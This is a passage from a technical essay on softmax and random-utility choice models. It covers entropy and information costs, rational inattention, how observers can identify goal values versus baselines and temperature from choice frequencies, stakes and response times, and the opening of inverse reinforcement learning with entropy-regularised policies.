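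An old objection to theories of this kind is that finding the best trade-off between value and effort is harder than finding the best goal, so an agent too limited to find the best goal could hardly find the best trade-off. Ortega and Braun reply that the agent need not find this trade-off. It can draw options at random, keep the best one so far and stop when it runs out of time, while an observer describes the result with a softmax. They suggest interpreting β as the number of draws.

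That interpretation is only approximate. If the three-goal agent draws three times from its baseline of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and keeps the best, it chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.271, 0.513 and 0.216. Fitting a softmax with the same baseline to these probabilities gives β = 0.46 from the odds of A over B and β = 1.56 from the odds of B over C. The best of three draws also depends only on how the agent ranks the goals, so making A a hundred times more valuable would not change the probabilities. Ortega and Braun prove that the gap between the two distributions shrinks exponentially as the number of draws grows, but by then both put nearly all their probability on the best goal.

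The charge also affects the value of a set of goals to the agent. In an earlier version of their article, Mattsson and Weibull (2000) point out that their approach, unlike random utility, adjusts for the number of alternatives. With a uniform baseline, ten goals worth 1 each have a V of exactly 1. With Gumbel noise, the expected total for the winning goal is (log 10)/β higher than with a single goal, because the agent gets ten chances at a high noise draw.

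How hard it is to choose precisely may vary with the goals on offer. Steverson and colleagues observe that it is hard to pick the right garment from a drawer of similar ones and easy to pack the only computer in the room, and their model lets this difficulty depend on the set of options. Each set of goals then has its own β. Suppose β is 0.5 when the agent chooses between A and B and 2 when C is also available. The agent picks A 62% of the time from the pair and 87% of the time from all three. This violates regularity, the rule that adding an option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen, so no random utility model can produce these choices.

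Steverson and colleagues prove that this model makes the same predictions as divisive normalisation, a model from neuroscience in which the brain divides each value by a factor that depends on the whole set of options and then adds Gumbel noise. Choice frequencies alone therefore cannot show whether an agent is saving effort or has a noisy brain of this kind.

### Rational inattention

So far the agent has known what its goals are worth. In Matějka and McKay's *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, it starts out unsure and can investigate before choosing. The cost of investigating is 1/β times the expected reduction in the entropy of the agent's beliefs. Matějka and McKay motivate this with an agent that asks yes-or-no questions at a fixed cost each, since the expected number of questions is proportional to the reduction in entropy.

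They prove that the best strategy again produces the rule p(g) ∝ p0(g) exp(βu(g)), where u(g) is the true value of g, even though the agent never learns the true values exactly. The baseline p0(g) is the probability of choosing g averaged over all the situations the agent considers possible. It is part of the solution, because the agent sets it to maximise the expected value of V. The agent's beliefs about what goals are worth are therefore distinct from its baseline, although they help determine it.

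Suppose someone with β = 1 can keep a job worth 1 or open a café, which will be worth 2 if a planned railway station is built nearby and 0 otherwise. Solving Matějka and McKay's conditions for three beliefs about the station gives the following results.

| Believed chance of the station | Baseline probability of the café | Probability of the café if the station is coming | Probability of the café if it is not |
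|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| 0.40 | 0.284 | 0.518 | 0.127 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, the café is worth 2 and the job 1 in every row, yet the probability of choosing the café falls from 0.731 to zero. When the believed chance of the station is below about 0.27, the agent does not find it worth investigating and keeps the job. An observer who saw only the true values and the choices would have to attribute the change to the baseline, without knowing that the baseline came from the agent's beliefs about the station.

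Now suppose the chance of the station is 0.25 and there is a third goal, running a bus service along the same route, which is worth 3 if the station is not built and −3 if it is. The agent now has reason to find out about the station, and if it learns that the station is coming, it will prefer the café to the job. The probability of choosing the café when the station is coming rises from 0 to about 0.98. Matějka and McKay construct a similar case and prove that, whatever the information cost, adding an option can make an existing one more likely to be chosen. It follows that no random utility model can describe every rationally inattentive agent.

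The model reduces to the ordinary softmax when the agent has no reason to distinguish between its goals in advance, so that swapping their labels would leave its beliefs unchanged. The baseline is then uniform, and the choice probabilities do not otherwise depend on the beliefs.

Rational inattention also solves the problem of duplicate goals. If an agent knows that piano lessons on Tuesday and Wednesday are equally good, it treats them as a single goal, so adding the second does not change its probability of writing a book. Unlike a fixed baseline, the baseline in this model adjusts if one of the lessons is withdrawn.

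The same reasoning extends to goals that are similar but not identical. Matějka and McKay consider a train worth 1/2 and two buses, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. If the buses are always worth the same, the agent takes a bus half the time. If one is worth 1 exactly when the other is worth 0, the agent never takes the train, because one bus is always better and the agent only has to learn which. The modeller no longer has to group the goals by hand, but has to know how the agent believes their values are correlated.

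If every possible value in these examples doubled, the agent would acquire more information and choose more accurately, exactly as if β had doubled. Matějka and McKay note that the formula would also hold for an agent with a fixed capacity for information, which cannot acquire more. Doubling all the values would not change that agent's choices, because the effective cost of information would double too. Whether β stays constant when the stakes change therefore depends on what limits the agent's attention.

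### Spreading choices as a goal

Swait and Marley (2013), in *Probabilistic choice (models) as a result of balancing multiple goals*, treat random choice as the result of pursuing several goals at once. Steverson and colleagues describe this model as a trade-off between exploitation and exploration, whereas their own concerns the cost of precision. In Swait and Marley's model, the agent wants both to obtain valuable outcomes and to spread its choices, and the temperature is the weight it places on spreading them. Franke and Degen suggest informally that an agent might want this because, in a changing world, it will notice sooner that an option has improved if it keeps trying different ones.

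An agent that deliberately varies its choices can have the same choice probabilities as one that finds it effortful to be precise, but the two would respond differently to a device that made them precise without effort. Suppose the device would make the three-goal agent, with a uniform baseline and β = 1, choose A every time. If precision takes effort, the agent gets an expected value of 1.575 minus an information cost of 0.266 without the device, so it would gain about 0.69 by accepting. If the agent values entropy, it gets 1.575 plus 0.832 for entropy, so it would lose about 0.41. The man in Tolpin and Dobkin's example, who likes a mixture of scrambled eggs and porridge, would also refuse the device. *Not Just Noise* (Wallin, Swait and Marley, 2018) tests the multiple-goal interpretation experimentally.

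### Goals as preferred distributions

Active inference, a framework from neuroscience, describes perception and action as a single process of inference. It dispenses with a separate reward and expresses an agent's goals as a distribution P*(s) over outcomes s, with more probability on the outcomes the agent wants. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025), in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*, explain that the agent scores each plan partly by its risk, which is the KL divergence between the outcomes Q(s) it expects from the plan and the outcomes it prefers:

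Σ Q(s) log[Q(s)/P*(s)].

If we write the preferred distribution as P*(s) ∝ exp(βu(s)), minimising risk is the same as maximising expected value plus 1/β times the entropy of the outcomes. Goal values and temperature appear only as the product βu(s), so they trade off as they do in the softmax. Authors in this field call P* a prior preference. Unlike the baseline p0, it represents what the agent wants.

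Torresan and colleagues compared four ways of specifying P* in a simulated grid of nine squares. Each agent started in the top left corner and had to reach the bottom right, without knowing in advance where its moves would take it. Agents with hard goals put nearly all the preferred probability on a single square, while those with soft goals spread it over several squares according to each square's distance from the target. Half the agents also had goal shaping, meaning a different preferred distribution at each time step, so that the series traced a path to the target. They ran ten agents of each kind for 200 episodes of five steps. Of the 256 possible plans, six led to the target.

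The agents with hard goals and shaping did best, and all ten succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards. The agents with soft goals and shaping took longer to learn, and some still failed occasionally after the main learning phase. Without shaping, both kinds learned slowly and their success dropped sharply around episode 50, after which at least 60% reached the target in most episodes. Here the agents with soft goals did slightly better, spending 15% of the time at the target against 14.2% for those with hard goals. (These seem to be shares of all time steps, of which at most one in five can be at the target.) That is a small difference between groups of ten. The success of shaping is unsurprising because the experimenters supplied the route, but the agents without shaping learned more about the grid and between them found all six routes.

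The unshaped agents also came to favour some plans that did not reach the target, and Torresan and colleagues attribute this to the KL divergence. Suppose a hard goal puts a preferred probability of 0.92 on the target and 0.01 on each of the other eight squares. A plan that certainly leads to a wrong square has a risk of 4.6 at that step, while a plan that could lead to any of the nine squares with equal probability has a risk of 1.9. A familiar route to the target passes through three wrong squares first, so its risk over four steps is about 13.9. An untried plan with unknown results has a lower risk, about 7.6, and so looks better.

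The agents' other calculations partly corrected for this, and each agent took the action with the most combined support across plans. Together, these meant that an agent often went the right way even when its top-ranked plan was bad. Torresan and colleagues argue that softer goals reduce the problem. How strongly an agent prefers its goal can evidently affect what it learns as well as how consistently it chooses.

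### Costs other than entropy

More generally, the agent maximises Σ p(g)u(g) − C(p), where the cost of precision, C, is a convex function. This means that the cost of a mixture of two sets of probabilities is never higher than the average of their separate costs. Economists call these perturbed utility models. *Beyond the logit model* (Galichon, 2026) shows that every random utility model with continuous noise is equivalent to one of them, a connection that Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm studied in 2002. Thurstone's normal noise therefore has a matching cost function, as Gumbel noise does.

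Galichon interprets the cost as minus the average noise on the chosen option. For the three-goal agent with β = 1 and noise adjusted to have a mean of zero, the noise adds an average of 0.832 to the value of the chosen goal, which equals the entropy of the agent's choices. Since noise could produce the same choices as a cost, finding that an agent's choices fit a perturbed utility model does not show that the agent incurs any cost.

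Drew Fudenberg, Ryota Iijima and Tomasz Strzalecki examined the case in which the cost is a sum of separate terms, c(p(g)), one for each goal. For any two goals the agent sometimes chooses, the best probabilities then satisfy

u(g) − u(h) = c′(p(g)) − c′(p(h)),

where c′ is the slope of c. When the cost is (1/β)p log p, the slope contains a logarithm, and a difference in value fixes the ratio of two probabilities. With a cost of p², it fixes the difference between them instead.

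With a cost of p² and values of 2, 1 and 0, the agent chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. If A becomes unavailable, it chooses B with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25. The agent ignores C only when a much better option is available, which violates Luce's axiom.

Several properties of the softmax hold for all these costs. Adding the same amount to every value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because they sum to one. Multiplying the values and the cost by the same positive number also leaves them unchanged, so the scale of value is as hard to identify as before. Raising one goal's value never makes the agent choose that goal less often. Suppose the best probabilities are p before the rise and q after it. Since p was at least as good as q before the rise, and q is at least as good as p after it, the rise must add at least as much value under q as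 under p. The value added is the size of the rise times the goal's probability, so q must give the goal at least as much probability as p does.

Constant odds between two goals are much more specific to entropy. Steverson and colleagues credit Mattsson and Weibull with proving that an entropy cost with a constant weight is equivalent to independence from irrelevant alternatives. Entropy is also special in that splitting a choice into stages can leave the probabilities unchanged. In the example with the unequal baseline, the agent could first choose between A and the pair B and C, then choose between B and C if it picked the pair. The probabilities stay the same if the entropy cost has the same weight at both stages and the agent values the pair at its own V of 0.453. With a cost of p², splitting the choice this way would generally change them.

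The softmax gives every goal a positive probability, but this property is less distinctive. Steverson and colleagues explain that the slope of the entropy cost becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so abandoning a goal is never worthwhile. Any other cost with an infinite slope at zero has the same effect. Even with an entropy cost, a goal's probability can still fall to zero if the agent sets its own baseline, as in the neglected café example.

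The softmax result in rational inattention also depends on an entropy-based information cost. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) shows that with other information costs, and for a given set of initial beliefs, the choice probabilities can take the form of any random utility model with additive noise. Assuming that attention is costly, without specifying the cost, therefore gives no particular reason to expect a softmax.

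## Proofs about single choices: what frequencies reveal

Suppose an observer has watched an agent choose from the same set of goals (a "menu" in economics) so many times that the observer knows the choice frequencies exactly. Any remaining uncertainty about the agent's goal values is then an identification problem, not estimation error.

### One menu

A menu of n goals has n choice probabilities, but they sum to one, so only n − 1 can vary freely. Franke and Degen explain that n − 1 log-odds, each comparing one of the other goals with a single reference goal, hold the same information. Since the log-odds depend on both the baseline and the values, the frequencies determine only differences between goals in the sum βu(g) + log p0(g). In the previous section, an agent with values of 2, 1 and 0 and a baseline of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 chose A, B and C with probabilities of 0.343, 0.379 and 0.279.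 Every row of this table gives those probabilities.

| βu for A, B and C | Baseline for A, B and C | Most valued goal |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.100, 0.300, 0.600 | A |
| 0.208, 0.307, 0 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | B |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.416, 0.459, 0.124 | C |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.343, 0.379, 0.279 | None |

An observer who is sure that the baseline is uniform can rule out every row but the second. But one menu cannot test the softmax, because the softmax can fit any positive frequencies when the values are free. Similarly, *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok, 2008) cites a 1994 proof by Steven Berry that, for any given noise distribution and any frequencies, some set of values reproduces those frequencies. Gumbel noise and normal noise would each fit perfectly, with slightly different values.

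An observer who already knows the values can test the model. If A, B and C have values of 2, 1 and 0 and the baseline is uniform, the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must both equal β. For the agent in the table, they are −0.099 and 0.307, so no β fits.

### More menus

With three goals, the researcher can also offer the three possible pairs. The full menu has two free probabilities and each pair has one, for a total of five. The softmax has to match all five using only two ratios of weights, so the data can contradict it in three independent ways. With four goals, the menus have 17 free probabilities and the softmax has three ratios. The extra menus test independence from irrelevant alternatives.

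Observing choices from smaller menus does not help separate value from baseline. If the agent rescales its baseline to the goals on offer, each goal g keeps the weight p0(g) exp(βu(g)) in every menu, and the agent's choice probabilities depend only on these weights. All four rows of the table predict the same probabilities for every pair of goals.

If independence fails, some other random utility model may still fit. Haile and colleagues describe a test of this based on work by H. D. Block, Jacob Marschak and Jean-Claude Falmagne. One of its conditions is regularity, which some agents in the previous section violated. Another, for three goals, is that

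1 − p(A | A, B) − p(A | A, C) + p(A | A, B, C)

is not negative. In a random utility model this expression is the probability that A ranks last. For a softmax agent with β = 1, values of 2, 1 and 0 and a uniform baseline, it is 1 − 0.731 − 0.881 + 0.665, or 0.053. Falmagne proved that if all the conditions of this kind hold, some random utility model fits the choices from every menu.

### Changing the stakes

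Value and baseline do come apart if the researcher can change the values by a known factor. For the agent with the skewed baseline and β = 1, the log-odds of A over C are log(0.1/0.6) + 2, which is 0.208. If the stakes double, A is worth 4 more than C and the log-odds rise to 2.208. An observer who sees only these two figures can write

log[p0(A)/p0(C)] + βΔu = 0.208

log[p0(A)/p0(C)] + 2βΔu = 2.208,

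where Δu is u(A) − u(C) at normal stakes. Subtracting gives βΔu = 2, and the log baseline ratio must then be −1.792. The agent's baseline probability for A is therefore a sixth of that for C. Doing the same for B leaves only the first row of the table.

Doubling a payment may not double its value to the agent, so the researcher needs another way to change value by a known factor, such as changing the chance of success. Suppose the agent maximises expected value, each goal now succeeds only half the time, and failure has the same consequences for both. The difference between the goals' expected values is then halved, and the log-odds of A over C should be −0.792.

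The calculation also assumes a constant baseline, because the observer cannot solve for a third unknown with only two equations. An agent that values A and C equally would produce the same two figures if its baseline odds of A over C rose from 1.23 to 9.10 when the stakes doubled, perhaps because high stakes led it to drop a habit.

A change in β is just as damaging. The agent values A more than C but leans towards C out of habit. If β halves when the stakes double, every βu(g) stays the same, so the log-odds stay at 0.208. The observer would wrongly conclude that the agent values A and C equally and leans slightly towards A out of habit.

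A third level of stakes provides a partial check on whether β and the baseline are constant. If they are, the log-odds lie on a straight line and reach 4.208 at triple stakes, but some changes in β also give a straight line. Suppose β is 1 at normal stakes, 0.75 at double stakes and 0.667 at triple stakes. The log-odds are then 0.208, 1.208 and 2.208, so the observer would infer a βΔu of 1 and a log baseline ratio of −0.792. Whether β stays constant is a real concern in experiments on games. Haile and colleagues cite several in which a single noise distribution could not account for behaviour at different payoffs, and one in which it could.

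Under rational inattention the baseline generally does move, because the agent sets it using its beliefs about the payoffs. Kristensen and Zhu (2026), in *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models*, study an agent that knows part of each payoff, such as a price, and can learn about the rest at an information cost. They prove that with enough observed variation, a researcher can recover how payoffs and information costs depend on observed characteristics without knowing the agent's initial beliefs. The researcher can also recover those beliefs if agents do not differ in unobserved ways. If agents do differ in these ways, the researcher must assume that their beliefs are not too far from the truth in order to recover them. Choices carry little information about options that an agent never considers, like the café in the previous section.

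Another approach is to vary the influence unrelated to value. *Frame-dependent Random Utility* (2025) gives each option one weight when it is framed, for instance by a recommendation, and another when it is not. It proves that the choices identify all these weights, up to a common factor, if the researcher observes a menu with nothing framed and several framed versions of it, where every option is framed in at least one version and no version frames them all. This measures the effect of the framing, but not how much of an option's unframed weight is due to habit.

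### The unit of value

Doubling the stakes showed that βΔu is 2, but as in the basic model, multiplying β by a constant and dividing all the values by it still leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) uses a softmax for pairs of options, also known as the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, and resolves this ambiguity by fixing the scale of the noise.

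To say more, the researcher needs a unit from outside the model. Suppose paying the agent $10 to pursue A raises the log-odds of A over C by 0.5, and value is proportional to money over the relevant range. Then β is 0.05 per dollar, and a βΔu of 2 equals $40. This expresses the strength of the agent's preference in dollars but does not measure how much a dollar matters to the agent.

Ratios of preference weights do not need an outside unit. Suppose two people choose between jobs, and each person's value for a job is a weighted sum of weekly free hours and weekly pay. The choices identify β times each weight:

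| | β × weight on a free hour | β × weight on a dollar | Value of a free hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 0.2 | 0.01 | $20 |
| Second person | 0.4 | 0.02 | $20 |

Dividing each person's free-time coefficient by their pay coefficient cancels β and shows that both would give up $20 of pay for an extra free hour. The second person's coefficients are twice as large, which could mean either that they choose more consistently or that they care twice as much about both free time and money.

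Swait and Louviere (1993), in *The Role of the Scale Parameter*, warned marketing researchers that two data sets generated by identical preferences will have coefficients of different sizes if the noise variance differs. They proposed a test of whether the preference weights differ after allowing for a difference in scale. If the weights are in the same proportions, a researcher can estimate the ratio of the two βs by assuming that the weights are also the same size.

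A comparison of β between agents is only as reliable as the assumption that the unit of value is worth the same to each. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (Helzner, 2026) makes β identifiable in a softmax model of choice under uncertainty by fixing the ends of the utility scale. But this also makes the gap between the worst and best outcomes the same size for every agent by definition, so an agent that cares more about that gap will appear to have a higher β. Measuring β per dollar has the same weakness when one agent is much richer than another.

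### When more risk-averse agents seem to take more risks

Changing the unit can even reverse how a model ranks agents. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) gives an example in which an agent chooses between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. The utility of an amount x is x^(1−ω)/(1 − ω), where ω measures risk aversion, and a softmax with β = 1 turns expected utilities into choice probabilities. This model gives the following results.

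| Risk aversion, ω | Expected utility of gamble minus that of $5 | Probability of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 0.87 |
| 0.32 | −0.69 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 0.22 |
| 2 | −0.70 | 0.33 |
| 5 | −0.22 | 0.44 |

An agent with ω above about 0.19 prefers the $5. As ω increases, making the agent more risk-averse, the probability of gambling falls until ω reaches 0.75 and then rises again. It rises because this utility function flattens as ω increases, so the absolute differences in utility between these options shrink while the noise stays the same size. An observer who sees the agent gamble 33% of the time therefore cannot tell whether ω is 0.32 or 2.

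Apesteguia and Ballester prove that this happens for any two gambles that risk aversion ranks, under two standard families of utility functions and any independent, identically distributed noise. Their alternative adds the noise to ω instead of the utilities. The agent then takes the gamble whenever its momentary ω is below 0.19, which becomes less likely as its usual ω rises.

They fitted both models to the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment. The estimate of ω was 0.66 with noise added to utility and 0.75 with noise added to ω. Among the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87, so the gap was larger where the theory predicts more bias. However, the model with noise added to ω allows no mistakes when everyone would agree on the better option. Under this model, an agent offered a certain $5 or a certain $4 would never take the $4, but real people occasionally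 do through inattention.

### One random agent or many consistent ones

Surveys often record one choice from each of many people, and econometricians usually attribute the randomness in such data to differences between people. For example, each person in a population might have a fixed ranking of goals A, B and C and always pick their favourite from those available.

| Ranking, best first | Share of population |
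|---|---|
| A, B, C | 48.6% |
| A, C, B | 17.9% |
| B, A, C | 21.6% |
| B, C, A | 2.9% |
| C, A, B | 6.6% |
| C, B, A | 2.4% |

From the full menu, 66.5% of these people choose A. If A is unavailable, 73.1% choose B. For every menu, the population's choice frequencies match those of a single softmax agent with values of 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1. The β fitted to this population measures how much people's goals differ. The same could be true of a β fitted to human comparisons pooled to train a language model.

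Asking everyone to choose from the full menu twice distinguishes the two cases. People with fixed rankings always repeat their choice, whereas a softmax agent that chooses independently each time does so 51% of the time.

Most real populations are probably in between, with people who differ from each other and are also inconsistent. Suppose there are two goals, A and C, and each person chooses A with their own probability q. An observer who sees one choice per person learns the average of q. An observer who sees two also learns the average of q², which is the share of people who pick A both times, and can therefore work out how much q varies. If half of all choices are for A and 34% of people pick it twice, q has a standard deviation of 0.3.

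That still leaves many possible populations. Half the people could have q = 0.2 and the other half q = 0.8. Or 18% could always choose A, 18% could always choose C, and the other 64% could choose at random. Both populations would produce the same frequencies over three choices. Over four, 20.6% of the first population would choose A every time, compared with 22.0% of the second. Each additional choice per person reveals the average of one more power of q.

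All this assumes that a person's choices are independent of each other once we know their q. Someone who remembers their last answer and repeats it to seem consistent will look like a person with fixed goals.

Repeated choices also help when people are perfectly consistent but have four or more goals to rank. Suppose half of one population ranks the goals A, B, C, D and the other half ranks them B, A, D, C. In a second population, half rank them A, B, D, C and half B, A, C, D. Both populations produce the same choice frequencies in every menu, even though people who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first and D to C in the second. A researcher can distinguish the populations by asking the same people to choose between A and B and between C and D. *On the (Non-)Uniqueness of Random Non-Expected Utility* (2026) credits Peter Fishburn with showing in 1998 that choice frequencies generally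 do not determine the distribution of preferences. For choices between lotteries, Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proved in 2006 that they do if everyone maximises expected utility.

Greene and Hensher (2002), in *A Latent Class Model for Discrete Choice Analysis*, used repeated choices to look for groups with different preferences. They asked each of 274 drivers in New Zealand to choose between three hypothetical roads 16 times. The roads differed in travel time, cost and how often other cars followed closely behind. Their model assumes that each driver belongs to one of several classes, each with its own softmax coefficients. For each class, the model multiplies the probabilities of a driver's 16 choices, then averages these products across classes, weighted by class size. The model fitted best with three classes.

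| Class | Share of drivers | Coefficient on a minute of two-lane driving | Coefficient on a dollar | Implied value of an hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | −0.0089 | −0.157 | $3.39 |
| 2 | 27% | −0.0090 | −0.074 | $7.29 |
| 3 | 41% | −0.0051 | −0.245 | $1.25 |

The log-likelihood rose from −4,095 with a single softmax for everyone to −3,533 with three classes, far more than 16 extra parameters would achieve by chance. If the classes differed only in β, all their coefficients would differ by the same factor. But class 3 has a larger coefficient on cost and a smaller one on time than class 2, so the two classes must weigh money and time differently.

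Some researchers have argued that people differ mainly in how randomly they choose. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* allows for differences in both randomness and preference weights, and compares the resulting model with simpler ones on ten data sets. Even when such a model fits well, a person whose coefficients are all large might care more about everything rather than choose less randomly.

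### Noise of any shape

All these results assume something about the noise. Haile and colleagues studied quantal response equilibrium, a model of games in which each player responds noisily to the others, without such assumptions. Their proof, which also covers a single agent choosing alone, shows that for any fixed values and any positive choice probabilities, some noise with an average of zero produces those probabilities. This remains true if the noise terms must be independent, or if they must all have the same distribution, but not if both are required.

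In a simple example, A is worth 2, C is worth 0 and only A has noise. The noise is −3 with probability 0.9 and 27 with probability 0.1, so it averages zero. Nine times in ten, A's total is −1 and the agent chooses C, even though A has the higher value. So without restrictions on the noise, the choice frequencies from one menu carry no information about the values, not even their order.

Random utility models can still be useful, but their testable content comes from the restrictions on noise. For example, if swapping the labels of the goals leaves the joint distribution of the noise unchanged, a higher-valued goal is always chosen more often than a lower-valued one. In *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005) responded to an early version of the result by imposing this ordering directly on choice probabilities. They also required that raising a goal's value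 makes it more likely to be chosen.

We can also assume that the noise stays the same when the stakes change. Haile and colleagues prove that if we then rank the goals by how much their values rise, from most to least, the total probability of the top goals can never fall, however many of them we count. When the stakes double for the agent with the skewed baseline, A gains 2, B gains 1 and C gains nothing. The probability of A rises from 0.343 to 0.660, and that of A or B from 0.722 to 0.928. The probability of B alone falls, which is consistent with this result.

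Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2019), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a test based on a property called cyclic monotonicity. For two situations it requires that

Σ [p′(g) − p(g)] × [u′(g) − u(g)] ≥ 0,

where the primes mark the second situation. Doubling the stakes in the example gives 0.52, so the agent passes. The full test applies similar inequalities to longer series of situations. It needs no particular shape of noise, but it does need known changes in value.

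A researcher who can vary the options' values widely enough can recover the distribution of the noise. In the example with A worth 2, paying slightly more than 1 for choosing A would raise its probability from 0.1 to 1, and charging slightly more than 29 would reduce it to zero. These switching points show that A's total advantage is −1 with probability 0.9 and 29 with probability 0.1, which averages 2, the true difference in value. Someone who only tried payments and charges of up to 5 would not learn how large the rare advantage is and so could not recover this average.

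*Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) applies a similar method to an agent whose choices vary because its information varies. When the agent chooses between an uncertain option and a series of alternatives of known value, the choice frequencies show how often it rates the uncertain option above each value. Choices between two options therefore identify the distribution of the agent's beliefs, and its utilities up to their zero point and unit, but not how it breaks ties.

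### Response times

When the researcher cannot vary the stakes, the time each choice takes may help. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) show how to use this pattern to infer which of two options has the higher value without assuming a shape for the noise distribution.

Suppose an agent chooses A over C with probability p, and let F_A(t) and F_C(t) be the proportions of A choices and C choices made by time t. If

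F_C(t) ≤ [p/(1 − p)] F_A(t)

at every time t, then A is worth at least as much as C. The argument is short:

1. Let D be A's total advantage on a given occasion, including noise. The agent chooses A when D is positive and C when it is negative. A larger gap in either direction means a faster choice, so each time t corresponds to some size of gap d.
2. The probability of choosing A by time t is pF_A(t), which equals the probability that D is at least d. Likewise, (1 − p)F_C(t) is the probability that D is at most −d.
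3. The condition therefore means that, for every d, an advantage of at least d for A is at least as likely as an equally large one for C.
4. Adding up these differences over all d gives the average of D, which cannot then be negative. Because the noise averages zero, this average is u(A) − u(C).

Suppose A's advantage is 0.3 on 80% of occasions and −2.2 on the rest. The agent usually chooses A, but the average advantage is −0.2, so C has the higher value. The agent's rare choices of C are faster than its choices of A, which violates the condition, so the observer should not infer that A is better. The condition requires choices of C to be slower than choices of A throughout when p is close to one half, but allows them to be somewhat faster when p is large.

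If the noise is symmetric, response times can also reveal a preference between two goals that the agent has never had to choose between. Suppose the agent chooses A over B with probability p greater than one half. A's advantage is then negative with probability 1 − p and, by symmetry, more than twice its average with the same probability. The choices where it is more than twice its average are the fastest choices of A, and they make up a proportion (1 − p)/p of all A choices. The time by which the agent has made this proportion of its A choices therefore measures the difference in value between A and B. For p = 0.8, it is the time by which a quarter of the A choices are complete. If the corresponding time is longer when the agent chooses A over C, then C is closer in value to A than B is, so the agent prefers C to B.

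Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that any model with symmetric noise and this link between speed and value, including the softmax for pairs, generates data that satisfy their condition, so a researcher who already accepts the softmax loses nothing by checking the condition. But the method requires speed to depend only on the size of the advantage. If a habit acts like extra value for a familiar goal, it will also speed up choices of that goal, and the response times will reflect the sum of value and habit.

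## Proofs about sequences of actions: what trajectories reveal

Pursuing a goal usually takes many actions, so an observer who watches the whole pursuit sees much more than a single choice. But each action affects the situation the agent faces next. A student who goes to the library every evening may enjoy the library, or may put up with it for the sake of a degree. How well the actions distinguish these explanations depends on what the observer knows about the agent's surroundings and planning.

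### Markov decision processes

Researchers usually model sequences of choices as Markov decision processes. At each step, an agent in state s takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a) and moves to a new state s′ with probability T(s′|s, a), which depends only on s and a. The agent cares about the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from the agent's behaviour. Rewards play the role of goal values here, since a goal can be a state that the agent finds rewarding.

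Suppose a woman is writing a book and learning the piano, and spends each evening on one of them. The state is what she is doing tonight, and the action is her decision about tomorrow. Her reward has two parts. Let D be how much more an evening of writing is worth to her than an evening of practice, and let E be how much more she enjoys deciding to write than deciding to practise, perhaps because it makes her feel virtuous. Her discount factor is 0.5, which makes her very impatient but keeps the arithmetic simple.

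### The entropy-regularised policy

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study an agent that receives a bonus for entropy at every step. It maximises the expected discounted sum of r(s, a) plus λ times the entropy of π(·|s). Here λ is the temperature, so β = 1/λ. Its policy follows from the single-choice result:

1. Let V(s) be the most the agent can expect in total from state s onwards, including the entropy bonuses. The value of taking action a and then continuing as well as possible is Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′|s, a)V(s′).
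2. In state s, the agent chooses its probabilities to maximise Σ π(a|s)Q(s, a) plus λ times their entropy. This is the earlier problem of choosing one goal, with Q(s, a) in place of u(g).
3. The solution is a softmax, with π(a|s) proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ). The maximum attained is V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ).
4. The sum in step 3 equals exp(V(s)/λ). Dividing by it gives π(a|s) = exp[(Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ].

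If the agent also tended to choose some actions out of habit, that tendency would act like extra reward for those actions, as it did in single choices.

The writer has the same options tomorrow whatever she does tonight, so V(writing) − V(practising) is D, and her log-odds of deciding to write are (E + γD)/λ. With D = 2, E = 0, γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, the log-odds are 1, and she decides to write on 73.1% of evenings.

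### Two kinds of softmax agent

Another common model applies the softmax to the ordinary optimal Q-function, which assumes that the agent will act perfectly from the next step onwards and gets no reward for entropy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call an agent that follows this model Boltzmann-rational, and call the entropy-regularised one a maximum-causal-entropy agent. The two agents make the same choices in a one-step problem and in the writer's case, but they can differ when actions lead to different numbers of options.

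Suppose a student chooses between law and medicine, and later chooses a speciality. Law offers one speciality and medicine offers ten, each speciality is worth 1, and there is no discounting. With λ = 1, a Boltzmann-rational student chooses law half the time, because the best speciality is worth the same in each field. An entropy-regularised student also values the freedom to choose among ten specialities at log 10, and so chooses medicine 10 times in 11. The same problem arises when a goal is offered twice. An observer who assumed the entropy-regularised student was Boltzmann-rational would conclude that medicine was worth about 2.3 more than law.

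Skalse and Abate suggest that the entropy-regularised model may suit people with limited abilities, who would rather take a direct train than a slightly faster route with connections they might miss. The model captures only part of this, because V(s) is never lower than the best Q(s, a). The agent therefore gains from having several good options but loses nothing when a disastrous one is added.

### A reward for every value function

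Rearranging the policy formula gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a)V(s′).

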